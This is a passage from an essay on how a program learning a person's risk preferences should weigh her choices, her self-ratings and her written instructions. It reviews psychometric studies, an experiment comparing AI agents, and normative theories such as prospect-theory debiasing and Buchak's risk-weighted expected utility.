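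However, none of these corrections would reveal much about Kate's attitude to risk. Her value function and probability weights give each lottery a single value, so her choices are already transitive and unaffected by irrelevant alternatives. Cumulative prospect theory also satisfies stochastic dominance. Kate could therefore satisfy all three axioms and still value a 10% chance of $100 at $18.60. Independence is the axiom that rules out her probability weighting, and the evidence on it is the most divided.

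A learner can show Kate exactly where she violates independence. She values a 50% chance of any prize at 42% of the prize, so a coin flip for $100 is worth $42 to her and a coin flip for $42 is worth $17.64. A 10% chance of $100 is worth $18.60 to her, so she prefers it to the coin flip for $42. Because she regards $42 and the coin flip for $100 as equally good, independence lets us replace the $42 prize with a coin flip for $100, which turns the gamble into a 25% chance of $100. Independence therefore implies that she prefers a 10% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $100.

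Kate might well think something has gone wrong, but she could fix it in different ways. Suppose she wants to follow expected utility with constant relative risk aversion. If she keeps her answer of $42 for the coin flip, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $5.60 to her, and the program should take the sure $15. If she keeps her answer of $18.60 for the 10% chance, the coin flip is worth about $60, and the program should take the lottery. She might instead value certainty for its own sake, and so refuse to treat the coin flip as a replacement for a sure $42. Her original answers then stand, and the program should again take the lottery.

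Even a learner that treats the conflict as a mistake therefore needs to know which answer Kate would change. Asking her is better than assuming, but how the learner asks could affect what she says. Humphrey and Kruse's participants moved towards whichever argument they read, so explaining only the case for independence would probably make Kate look more like an expected utility maximiser than she would after hearing both sides. The learner could instead show her the conflicting choices together, give the best reason for each way of resolving them, and let her leave them as they are.

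## Should the learner trust what people choose or what they say?

A learner that shows Kate two conflicting choices and asks which one she would change is relying on what she says. It could also have started by asking her how much risk she likes to take. Stated preferences are those that people report in words or on a scale, and revealed preferences are those that researchers infer from choices. Many economists trust only revealed preferences, because anyone can claim to be daring, whereas a choice between lotteries that pay real money has consequences. Financial companies often just ask their clients how much risk they like to take.

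*Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) discusses three tests of a measure of risk attitude: whether people get similar scores when they retake it, whether it agrees with other measures, and whether it predicts what people do. Paid lottery tasks have done surprisingly badly on all three.

### Is there one attitude to measure?

If Kate has a single attitude to risk, different measures of it should rank her at roughly the same place among other people. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin each spend a day completing 39 measures. In 22, people rated their own willingness to take risks or related traits, such as impulsiveness. Eight recorded risky activities such as smoking and gambling, and nine came from tasks, most with real payments.

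On average, a self-rating and a task correlated at only 0.06. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two participants at random, the one who claims to take more risks also takes more in a given task about 52% of the time. The tasks also correlated weakly with one another. When Frey and colleagues averaged each person's rank across the tasks, the result looked almost as if they had ranked people at random.

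Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from the self-ratings and reported activities. This is a single score for what the measures share, much as general intelligence reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. When 109 participants returned six months later, their new scores correlated at 0.85 with their old ones. But the general factor accounted for only about 19% of the variation across all 39 measures, and for almost none of the variation in the tasks. Separate factors captured attitudes to risk in particular areas, including health, money, recreation and driving.

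*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a much larger analysis, which combined 358 measures from long-running surveys of 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and it was about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. The table compares the two studies.

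| Kind of measure | Average correlation with others of its kind, Frey and colleagues | The same, Bagaïni and colleagues | Correlation after six months, Frey and colleagues | Reliability, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported activities | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

A reliability of 0.25 means that real differences between people account for a quarter of the variation in scores, and random error accounts for the rest. If the errors are independent, Kate would have to do a typical task about five times before her average score was as reliable as one typical self-rating.

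A more detailed model of choice does not remove the disagreement. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, fitted prospect theory to the choices that the same 1,507 people made in three of the tasks. Two were sets of lotteries. The third was a game in which people turned over cards one at a time, winning money for each good card, until they stopped or hit a bad card that cost them money. In the two lottery tasks, the median loss aversion, λ, was 1.36 and 1.64, and the median exponent, α, was 0.62 and 0.86, respectively. In the card game, the median λ was 0.43 and the median α was 0.10.

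If people give a 50% chance the same weight for gains and losses, the lottery medians imply that someone wants to win between $1.64 and $1.78 on a coin flip for each dollar they could lose. The card game medians imply that the same person would risk losing $4,600 to win $1. Nobody would accept that bet, so a learner that estimated Kate's parameters from a card game could not use them for coin flips. Even people's ranks on the same parameter hardly carried over between tasks, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences as they answer, using whatever strategy the task encourages.

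### Could noise be hiding the agreement?

Two measures of the same attitude can correlate weakly because both are noisy. If the noise in each is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

With the average reliabilities in the table, a self-rating and a task that measured exactly the same attitude would correlate at only about 0.39. An observed correlation of 0.1 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.26. Noise could therefore reduce the correlation by more than half, but even without noise it would be modest.

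*Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) develops ways to correct for noise and applies them to surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. The method requires two measurements of each attitude. If the noise in the two answers is independent, whatever they share must reflect the person's attitude. The correlations between four measures of risk attitude ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it.

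*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) applied the same correction for noise to data from 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Correlations between different paid tasks rose from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88, but correlations between paid tasks and self-ratings rose only from 0.09–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement among similar lottery tasks, but a wide gap remains between what people choose in those tasks and how they rate themselves.

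Bokern and colleagues also compared the answers with official records of people's savings, investments, debts and self-employment, and with survey answers about following the rules on handwashing and distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every self-rating had a statistically significant link to at least six of the seven behaviours, while no paid task had such a link to more than three. About 30% of people had investments, and after the correction for noise, those who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to have them. The paid tasks remained weak predictors even after the correction, and Bokern and colleagues found little evidence that this was because the tasks were difficult.

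The larger analysis also suggests that noise is not the main reason measures disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of two measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed. Whether the measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life explained much more.

Tasks can also disagree because of how they turn choices into numbers. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, used three methods to estimate risk aversion, r, for 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund:

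- **One choice among four pensions.** The safest paid €2,050 or €1,970 a month with equal chances, and the riskiest €3,200 or €1,100. The median r was 3.11.
- **Five choices between two pensions.** Each pair depended on the previous answers. The median r was 5.55.
- **Dividing €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment.** The later payment earned interest. The median r was 0.23.

They then tested the same methods on 10,000 simulated people with known values of r. Even when everyone chose exactly as their r required, the choice among four pensions gave an average r of 2.57 instead of the true 4.29. Anyone with an r above 4.37 picks the safest pension, and the method records an r of 5.5 for all of them, whether their true value is 5 or 20.

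Random answers looked like different attitudes in different tasks, as they did with simple lists of coin flips and sure amounts. Someone who always answered at random would typically appear to have an r of 2.88 in the five choices between pensions, but 0.05 when dividing the €10,000. When half of the simulated answers were random, the simulated people were about as inconsistent across methods as the real members. Goossens and colleagues therefore suggest that random answers may explain much of the puzzle.

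Another explanation also fits. Both payments in the third method were certain, so it measured how people like to spread money over time. A person could reasonably have a different attitude to that than to risk.

Misunderstanding may have a similar effect. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, asked 97 economics students to make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with dice. Among students working through long lists of paired lotteries, those who made mistakes in recording their practice results were more likely to become cautious afterwards. There was no such link among students who picked one lottery from a short list. Snowberg and Yariv find more measurement error outside student samples like this one, so a learner that serves the general public will probably face noisier choices than many laboratory studies suggest.

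### What do people draw on when they rate themselves?

Self-ratings predict a surprising amount, given that people have nothing at stake when they answer. *How People Know Their Risk Preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) investigated how people arrive at these ratings. Participants in two large German studies rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then described what they had been thinking about. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the results, *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*, most people thought of their own experiences and behaviour, including decisions such as marrying, moving or quitting a job. They focused on familiar risks that they had taken voluntarily and could control.

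A person rating their own willingness to take risks can look back over years of decisions, many with far higher stakes than an experimenter could offer. The self-rating is therefore partly a summary of revealed preferences, and it can cover a much longer period than a task, which records only a few minutes of behavior.

This also makes the success of self-ratings less impressive. If Kate calls herself a financial risk taker because she remembers buying shares, her rating will match her share ownership even if she bought them on a colleague's recommendation and never thought about the risk. Her rating might still help a learner predict whether she will buy more, but it would not show that she is comfortable with risk.

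Memory could bias the ratings too. Most people mentioned risks they had taken, and only a minority mentioned risks they had avoided. In one of the two studies, most people who had taken a risk in the past year said it had been worthwhile. Someone who made the same decisions but whose gambles happened to turn out badly might rate themselves differently.

A substantial minority also compared themselves with other people. A climber who gives herself a 5 because her friends are more reckless may take far more risks than an accountant who gives himself a 7. People may also adjust their answers when they can gain from it, such as when a bank offers certain investments only to clients who say they accept risk.

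Some of the agreement among self-ratings could come from how people habitually answer questionnaires. Frey and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it. They cite research on impulsiveness in which self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by people who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. The Dutch records are also strong evidence against this explanation, because they show what people had done with their money rather than what they said about it.

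Self-ratings may also reflect parts of a risk attitude that simple tasks miss. Suppose Kate has an even chance of getting $50 or $100. She must also accept a coin flip that adds or subtracts $20, but she can choose whether it comes with the $50 or the $100. A prudent person, in economists' sense of the word, takes the flip with the $100, where she can better afford to lose. The average is $75 and the standard deviation is about $29 either way, so a learner that compared only averages and standard deviations could not distinguish the options. Economists also study temperance, a preference for keeping two unavoidable risks apart instead of facing both in the same situation.

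*Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) measured prudence, temperance and risk aversion in 658 German children and adolescents. Prudence was linked to the pupils' reported health-related behaviour, particularly smartphone use, but risk aversion was not. Answers to the usual survey question correlated with prudence and temperance about as strongly as with risk aversion, which helps explain why the answers predict behaviour that a simple lottery task does not. A learner that uses the standard one-parameter utility curve cannot separate prudence from risk aversion, because a single parameter, r, determines its estimates of both.

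### Choices against written instructions

People can give an AI agent more detail through instructions in their own words than through a rating from 0 to 10, but they may leave out something important. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get an extremely long layover that they never thought to rule out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment that compares instructions with choices.

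Their 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, five were hard, and six could reveal the two Allais effects or their opposites. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing, and could look back at their choices and at figures such as each lottery's average payment.

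Finally, the participants chose between 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to judge the agents. Their bonus could depend on their own decisions or on an agent's, which gave them a reason to take each step seriously. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. One agent saw a participant's first 13 choices, and the other saw the written instructions.

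| Information used to predict the new choices | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using an expected utility model with logit errors | 75% |

Most of the agents' accuracy came from knowing what people in general choose. Agents given the person's instructions were six percentage points more accurate than an agent that knew nothing about the person, and agents given the person's choices were nine points more accurate. The three-point difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a decision out of 13.

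The choices were much quicker to collect, though. An agent given just two of them predicted as well as the one given the instructions, provided the choices were hard or designed to reveal the Allais effects. An agent given two easy choices predicted less well, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

The simple expected utility model did as well as the language model, and cumulative prospect theory gave similar results. Inconsistent choices also limited how accurate any learner could be. Four of the first five hard pairs came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which students often changed their answers to repeated questions. If these participants were as inconsistent as those students, a learner that knew which lottery each of them preferred would predict only about 82% of their hard choices. The agent that saw their earlier choices predicted 69%.

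Ellis and Huang conclude that people's instructions did worse mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's choices, an agent that followed them did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" payment and the "chance" of getting it.

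This shows that written instructions can contain the necessary information, but not that people know their own preferences well enough to supply it, because Claude wrote its instructions from their choices. The writer also mattered, since instructions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote from the same choices did no better than the ones people wrote themselves.

### Who benefits from showing instead of telling?

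Choices predicted better than instructions by a wider margin for people who departed more from expected utility. Ellis and Huang counted how many times, from zero to four, each person's first choices showed one of the Allais effects or its opposite. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. They estimated accuracy at 77% from instructions and 78% from choices for people with no such patterns, and at about 61% and 68% for people with four.

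Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences like these are harder to describe. Someone who follows expected utility has to explain only how much they value different amounts of money, while someone who also distorts probabilities has to explain the distortion too. Carelessness could contribute, because people who answer at random will produce some of these patterns and are hard to predict from anything. But carelessness would also make their earlier choices less informative, so it explains the larger drop for instructions only if their instructions were especially poor.

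The choices predicted better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Luck could produce most of this variation between people, because the two agents' predictions differed on only about a quarter of decisions, or roughly three per person. If the choices had the same slight advantage for everyone, and each decision had a one in four chance of producing different predictions, we would expect the choices to predict better for about 47% of people and the instructions for about 31%.

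Participants had to decide which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not reliably better than chance. They usually picked the agent they expected to do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference. Anyone would have found it hard to pick correctly, because a lead of one or two decisions is mostly luck. Still, the result means that a learner would gain little by asking Kate whether her choices or her instructions are a better guide.

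Giving an agent both sources does not settle how much weight each should get. When the two Claude agents disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The agent given the choices scored three points higher overall, so it must have been right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent given the instructions in the other 11. Yet when Claude received both sources, it followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the companies train their models. A developer who gives a model both sources without saying how to weigh them may therefore be letting its training determine how much Kate's choices count.

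### Guessing from other text

A learner may also be able to use text that Kate never meant as an instruction, such as messages about her job or her holidays. In the study by Arslan and colleagues, people wrote short descriptions of the risks they had been thinking about, and strangers could estimate from these alone how the writers had rated themselves. The strangers were just as accurate for writers who were much older or of the opposite sex.

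Language models can make similar guesses, but they may rely on stereotypes. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 people another model had invented. When asked directly about each person's attitude as an investor, one model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, classified 94.5% of the women as risk averse but only 24.5% of the men.

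When the same model had to choose between lotteries and sure amounts as each person would, the difference almost disappeared, with a fitted λ of 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men. The descriptions were the same in both tests, so at least one set of answers must be wrong about the people described. Nobody can check which, because those people do not exist. The first result matches the direction of earlier research on men and women, but matching an average does not make the guess about Kate correct.

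Liu and colleagues then trained the models to be more consistent, using labels from the direct question. This training could make a model apply its stereotypes more widely. Both models are much weaker than current ones, which may draw more on what a person has done. Binz and colleagues found that demographic details hardly improved predictions of people's choices, which suggests that a learner should look in the text for what a person has done and give little weight to age or gender.

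### Why choices win in one place and self-ratings in another

Two findings about lottery tasks are compatible because they concern different kinds of decisions. Ellis and Huang found that thirteen choices between lotteries predicted new choices better than people's own instructions did. The new choices were also between lotteries, of almost the same kind, and people made them in the same session of about half an hour. In the Dutch study, lottery choices hardly predicted who invests or starts a business. People had made those decisions over many years, with their own money and in situations where nobody stated the odds.

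The studies also measured success differently. A correlation shows how well a measure distinguishes between people, so predicting what nearly everyone does doesn't raise it. The 74% accuracy in Ellis and Huang's experiment, however, includes the 65% that an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the person. A task can therefore correlate weakly with everything else and still add a few percentage points of accuracy by helping to predict how one person's lottery choices differ from another's.

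The studies also used different kinds of statements. When Kate rates herself, she draws on memories of jobs and investments. For the written instructions, she had to explain how she wanted an agent to choose between lotteries, which most people have never done. Ellis and Huang's experiment did not try to predict pension decisions, and the Dutch study did not test written instructions, so neither shows whether choices or statements would be better for an agent that manages someone's savings.

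### Using both

Whether the learner should rely on choices or statements depends on its task. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* likewise concludes that the best method depends on the question and on the people involved. If the learner will choose between options with stated odds, such as insurance policies with known payouts, it should rely mainly on Kate's recent choices between similar options. If it needs a first guess about how she will approach investing over the next decade, it should ask her to rate her own attitude to risk, preferably through several questions specifically about money.

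Self-ratings have no units, so they cannot replace choices when the program needs a number. The program can't work out from a rating of 7 out of 10 whether Kate would prefer a sure $15 to a 10% chance of $100. But choices reveal little about situations that have never come up. If Kate says that she will never risk her rent money, the program should give that statement weight even if she accepts every $10 bet it offers her, since none of those bets puts her rent at risk.

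The learner could treat both choices and statements as noisy evidence and weight each by how well it has predicted similar decisions by other people. Suppose Kate rates her willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation above average. Even if the true correlation with a lottery task is 0.39, the highest in the Dutch data, the learner should raise its estimate of her score on that task by only 0.39 standard deviations. Its uncertainty would fall by 8%, so a few well-chosen lottery questions would matter more than the rating. The same rating would raise the estimated probability that she has investments from about 30% to about 41%, and the lottery questions would add little to that estimate.

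The learner also has to decide how far evidence from one area of life applies to another. It could give Kate a general attitude to risk plus a separate adjustment for each area, much as Frey and colleagues' analysis does. Her choices about insurance would then mostly change the insurance adjustment and only slightly change the estimates for driving or health. Data from other users would show how large that effect should be. The learner should also expect its estimates to become outdated, and more quickly for some people than others. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-ratings are most stable in middle age, so younger and older users may need to answer the questions again sooner.

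When Kate's statements and choices conflict, asking her about a specific choice is likely to be more useful than asking which of the two she trusts. Suppose she has written that she doesn't gamble, but keeps choosing a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $15. The program could show her that choice next to her instruction and ask what she meant. She might say she was thinking of casinos, or of sums she could not afford to lose. The program could then keep her rule for those cases and follow her choices for small bets. If she says instead that she hadn't noticed how often she was gambling, the program has a reason to give her earlier choices less weight.

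## Must the learner impose a normative model?

A program may know what Kate chooses and what she says about her choices, but it still has to act when the two conflict or when her choices conflict with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot give the program every premise it needs, so it has to make some normative assumption. It could assume expected utility, but economists and philosophers have also defended standards that require less consistency, and others that leave some decisions to the person.

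### Expected utility with the biases removed

Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about risky treatments contradict one another. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to use such answers. They take expected utility as the right standard for the decision and prospect theory as the best description of how people answer. The analyst fits prospect theory to the answers, discards the loss aversion and probability weighting, and keeps the utility curve.

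Health economists needed a correction of this kind because two standard survey questions that should agree under expected utility give different results. One describes a health condition and asks what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as living with that condition. The other gives the chance and asks which condition would be as good as the gamble.

Loss aversion can explain why they don't. Suppose death has a utility of 0, full health has 1, and a bad back has 0.70 for a patient with a λ of 2. When the first question offers the bad back for certain, she treats it as something she already has. Full health is then a gain of 0.30 and death a loss of 0.70, which counts double. She is indifferent when

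p × 0.30 = 2 × (1 − p) × 0.70,

which gives p = 0.82. An analyst who assumed expected utility would record the bad back as having a utility of 0.82. But if the second question offers her an 82% chance of full health, nothing counts as a loss, and she names a condition that really does have a utility of 0.82. It is milder than the bad back she started with. Replacing the 2 in the equation with 1 once the analyst has estimated it brings both questions back to 0.70.

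In Bleichrodt and colleagues' own experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. They would still rather ask people to reconsider inconsistent answers, and they recommend the correction when that is impossible. It suits these cases because it always produces a decision and uses all of the person's answers.

The correction can change a person's valuations a great deal. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's four median parameters would pay about $14.80 for a 10% chance of $100, because the 10% counts as 18.6% and 0.186^(1/0.88) is about 0.148. Without the weighting, the calculation is 0.1^(1/0.88), so the chance is worth about $7.30 under the corrected model. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 is also acceptable under that model, though the person would refuse it.

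The result depends on which parameters the analyst regards as biases. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky attributed both the bend in the value function and probability weighting to the same psychology, in which people respond less to changes further from a reference point. Kahneman and Tversky also thought people would want to correct their departures from expected utility. Sugden infers that they would count the bend as a bias too, at least for modest sums. Removing it leaves a person who cares only about the average payoff.

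The analyst could also skip prospect theory and fit an expected utility curve directly to the person's answers. Sugden notes that this might match their choices better than the corrected model does. The table compares these approaches for a person whose prospect theory parameters equal the 1992 medians. The last row uses the single power curve that comes closest to the two prices in the first row.

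| Treatment of the person's choices | Price for a 10% chance of $100 | Price for a 50% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy them | $14.80 | $37.40 |
| Remove the weighting, keep the curve | $7.30 | $45.50 |
| Remove the weighting and the curve | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Fit expected utility directly | $5.40 | $41.60 |

If the alternative to the 10% chance is a sure $9, the learner chooses the lottery under two of these four approaches and the $9 under the other two. The three approaches that impose expected utility don't all lead to the same choice, so a developer who imposes it must still decide which parts of a person's psychology to keep, which is also a normative decision.

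### Can people be exploited for breaking the axioms?

People who break the axioms of expected utility may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain, which economists call a money pump. This is an argument for imposing expected utility that does not depend on intuitions about rationality. In the simplest case, someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a cent for each swap and end up with the option they started with, three cents poorer.

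Kate's preferences are transitive, so a dealer would need to exploit her violation of independence instead. Suppose she holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it pays $70. For $1, the dealer offers to change the second-stage prize to an 80% chance of $100. She values the original 25% chance of $70 at about $20 and the resulting 20% chance of $100 at about $26, so she pays. If she reaches the second stage, she values the 80% chance of $100 at only about $61, so she pays another $1 to change back to a sure $70. She then has her original prize but is $2 poorer than if she had refused both offers. If she never reaches the second stage, she is $1 poorer.

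But Kate can protect herself without adopting expected utility. If she foresees that she will change back, she can refuse the first offer, although this means keeping a ticket she likes less. She can also accept the first offer and stick to her plan. The dealer also has to know her preferences and find her at the right moments, which rarely happens to people. It could happen more easily to software that copied Kate's weights and traded for her thousands of times a day.

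Resisting the pump also doesn't show that someone has consistent preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a person who never exchanges anything. Nobody can pump money out of this person, but no single ranking of the options explains their behaviour, because they prefer whatever they own. The threat of exploitation also doesn't determine which of her preferences Kate should change, because she could defeat the dealer by becoming more willing to gamble at the second stage or less willing at the first.

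### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection to correcting biases. The method treats Kate as if psychological errors distorted the consistent preferences of a rational agent inside her. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this agent.

"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" describes a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he may still feel drawn to the one displayed more prominently, and following that inclination would break no principle of sound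 reasoning. The display would then influence a person with no reasoning flaws, so removing Joe's flaws need not uncover a stable preference.

They also doubt that probability weighting is a reasoning error. Most experiments tell people the exact odds, and someone who has just been told that an outcome has a 1% chance will say 1% if asked how likely it is. Prospect theory describes them as choosing as if the chance were larger. That pattern would be evidence of a mistake only if they were trying to calculate expected utility and used the wrong number.

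The objection does not apply to every kind of error. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who overpays for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake. Price provides a standard there that does not depend on the person's psychology. There is no such standard for the value of a coffee mug. In one experiment, students valued a mug at a median of $7.12 when they already owned it and $3.12 when they did not. The two figures are inconsistent, but the axioms do not determine which one to correct.

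Defenders of the method can drop the assumption of an inner agent, a perfect reasoner hidden inside each person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences are coherent. On the structural account, correcting someone's preferences means finding a coherent version of them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but the learner must choose among coherent versions. Kate could keep her price of $42 for the coin flip and change her price for the 10% chance, or do the reverse.

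Sugden would keep the calculation and drop the claim that it reveals what people truly prefer. He calls this regularisation. The decision-maker chooses a theory that describes people's choices, a standard that the final decisions should meet, and a rule for getting from the first to the second. A good rule changes nothing if people's choices already meet the standard. The decision-maker is responsible for the standard and has to justify it. Health officials owe the public consistent reasons for their decisions, but a private citizen can say that she makes each choice separately and doesn't care whether her choices are consistent.

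Sugden suggests that the same reasoning could apply to a financial adviser, whose client may expect a consistent plan without knowing what it should look like. A program that manages Kate's savings is in a similar position. Its developer could tell her that the program takes stated odds at face value as a matter of policy, and let her object, which is more honest than telling her that she really prefers the sure $15.

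### A wider standard of rationality

The learner could instead adopt a standard that permits more attitudes to risk. We can respond to Allais's problem in three ways, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*: call the usual choices irrational, redescribe the options so that the choices fit expected utility, or reject expected utility as a requirement. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the requirement. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), she argues that rational choice has three components: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk.

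*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) approaches her theory by rewriting expected utility. Rank the possible utilities of a lottery from worst to best, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. The person is sure of at least u₁, has a probability P₂ of gaining the extra u₂ − u₁, and so on:

EU = u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, passes each of these probabilities through a risk function r:

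REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU equals expected utility if r leaves probabilities unchanged, but a person whose r squares them is risk averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins 200 units of utility or loses 100. Its expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, but its REU with squared probabilities is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the person refuses. Squaring values a lottery as if the person would play it twice and keep the worse result.

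This risk function permits Allais's choices. Write u for the utility of $1 million, with u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1. Taking the certain million requires

u > 0.99²u + 0.10²(1 − u), that is, u > 0.33.

Taking the 10% chance of five million over the 11% chance of one million requires

0.10² > 0.11²u, that is, u < 0.83.

With a square-root utility function, u is about 0.45, so someone with that function can rationally make both choices. The one losing ticket lowers r from 1 to about 0.98 when it makes a certain outcome uncertain, but only from 0.012 to 0.010 when the chance was already small.

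For gains, REU has the same mathematical form as cumulative prospect theory, with r in place of the weighting function w, but Buchak treats r as part of a reasonable strategy for getting what one wants. Even if two people value money equally and estimate the odds equally well, one may care more about securing a decent result and the other about a chance of a great one. A program that adopted Buchak's standard would correct framing effects, since REU applies to final outcomes, but could leave Kate's price of $18.60 for the 10% chance unchanged.

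However, if Kate's weights come from misjudging the odds, the program should correct her under Buchak's standard too. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell risk weighting from simple errors about probability. A wider standard therefore allows for legitimate attitudes to risk but does not help the learner tell them from mistakes.

The main philosophical objection to REU concerns decisions made in sequence. REU can violate the sure-thing principle, that a person should ignore any event in which the options give the same result. Briggs (2020) argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that violating it can lead people to adopt a strategy that is worse than some available alternative whatever happens, as Kate did with the dealer.

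Such a person may also pay to avoid information, a problem that Briggs raises in *Risk*. The person with the squared risk function and the square-root utility, for example, prefers the certain million to Allais's gamble. Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the winning ticket is among the 89 for which both options pay a million. If it isn't, she will choose between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million, and she will gamble. Agreeing to be told therefore gives her the same prospects as Allais's gamble, which she values at about $985,000, so she would pay up to about $15,000 not to be told. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to pay to avoid free information that could only help her choose.

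Buchak replies that these arguments do not show REU maximisers to be irrational, though she accepts that they reveal some drawbacks of the theory. How much these drawbacks matter depends on who is choosing. A program can commit to a plan and carry it out more reliably than Kate can, so it may be able to avoid the trap.

A program that makes many decisions also has to choose how many of them to consider together. With the squared risk function and utility proportional to money, a person refuses a single coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. A package of a hundred such flips has an REU of about $4,150, so the same person should accept it, just as a loss-averse Kate would. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a practical case of this problem. A client may want every investment to be safe and also want to be sure of a comfortable retirement, but many safe investments with low returns can leave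 her with too little. REU allows the adviser to follow either attitude, so the adviser has to choose between them.

Another wider standard is weighted-linear utility, a theory by Bottomley and Williamson that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. It gives good outcomes less weight because of their size rather than their rank. Unlike REU, it requires someone who is indifferent between two options to also be indifferent between choosing one of them and letting a coin toss decide. Some students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment paid for a coin flip, so they might reject that requirement.

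### Keeping only what survives a change of frame

A more modest learner would ignore Kate's choices that depend on irrelevant details, rather than correct them. Infante and colleagues describe a version of this that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the wording or order of the options. If the person chooses X over Y under all conditions, the learner treats X as better for her, but if her choice reverses under some conditions, it draws no conclusion.

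When the question mentioned losses, the students described earlier would accept a bad outcome $30 worse only if the good outcome was at least $62 better. When it did not, $29 was enough. The typical student therefore accepts if the good outcome is $70 better and refuses if it is $20 better, whichever wording is used. Between $29 and $62, the choice depends on the wording, so the learner has no ranking to follow. Similarly, if Kate values a 10% chance of $100 at $18.60 when she reads the odds and $12 when she sees a picture of the tickets, the learner cannot determine whether she is better off with the lottery or a sure $15.

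Each new frame may reverse a choice that had been consistent so far, but it cannot restore a ranking that has already failed, so the more thoroughly a learner tests Kate, the fewer rankings it may have left. Bernheim and Rangel advise the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". That is reasonable advice for an economist writing a report, but it is harder to follow for a program that has to buy an insurance policy today.

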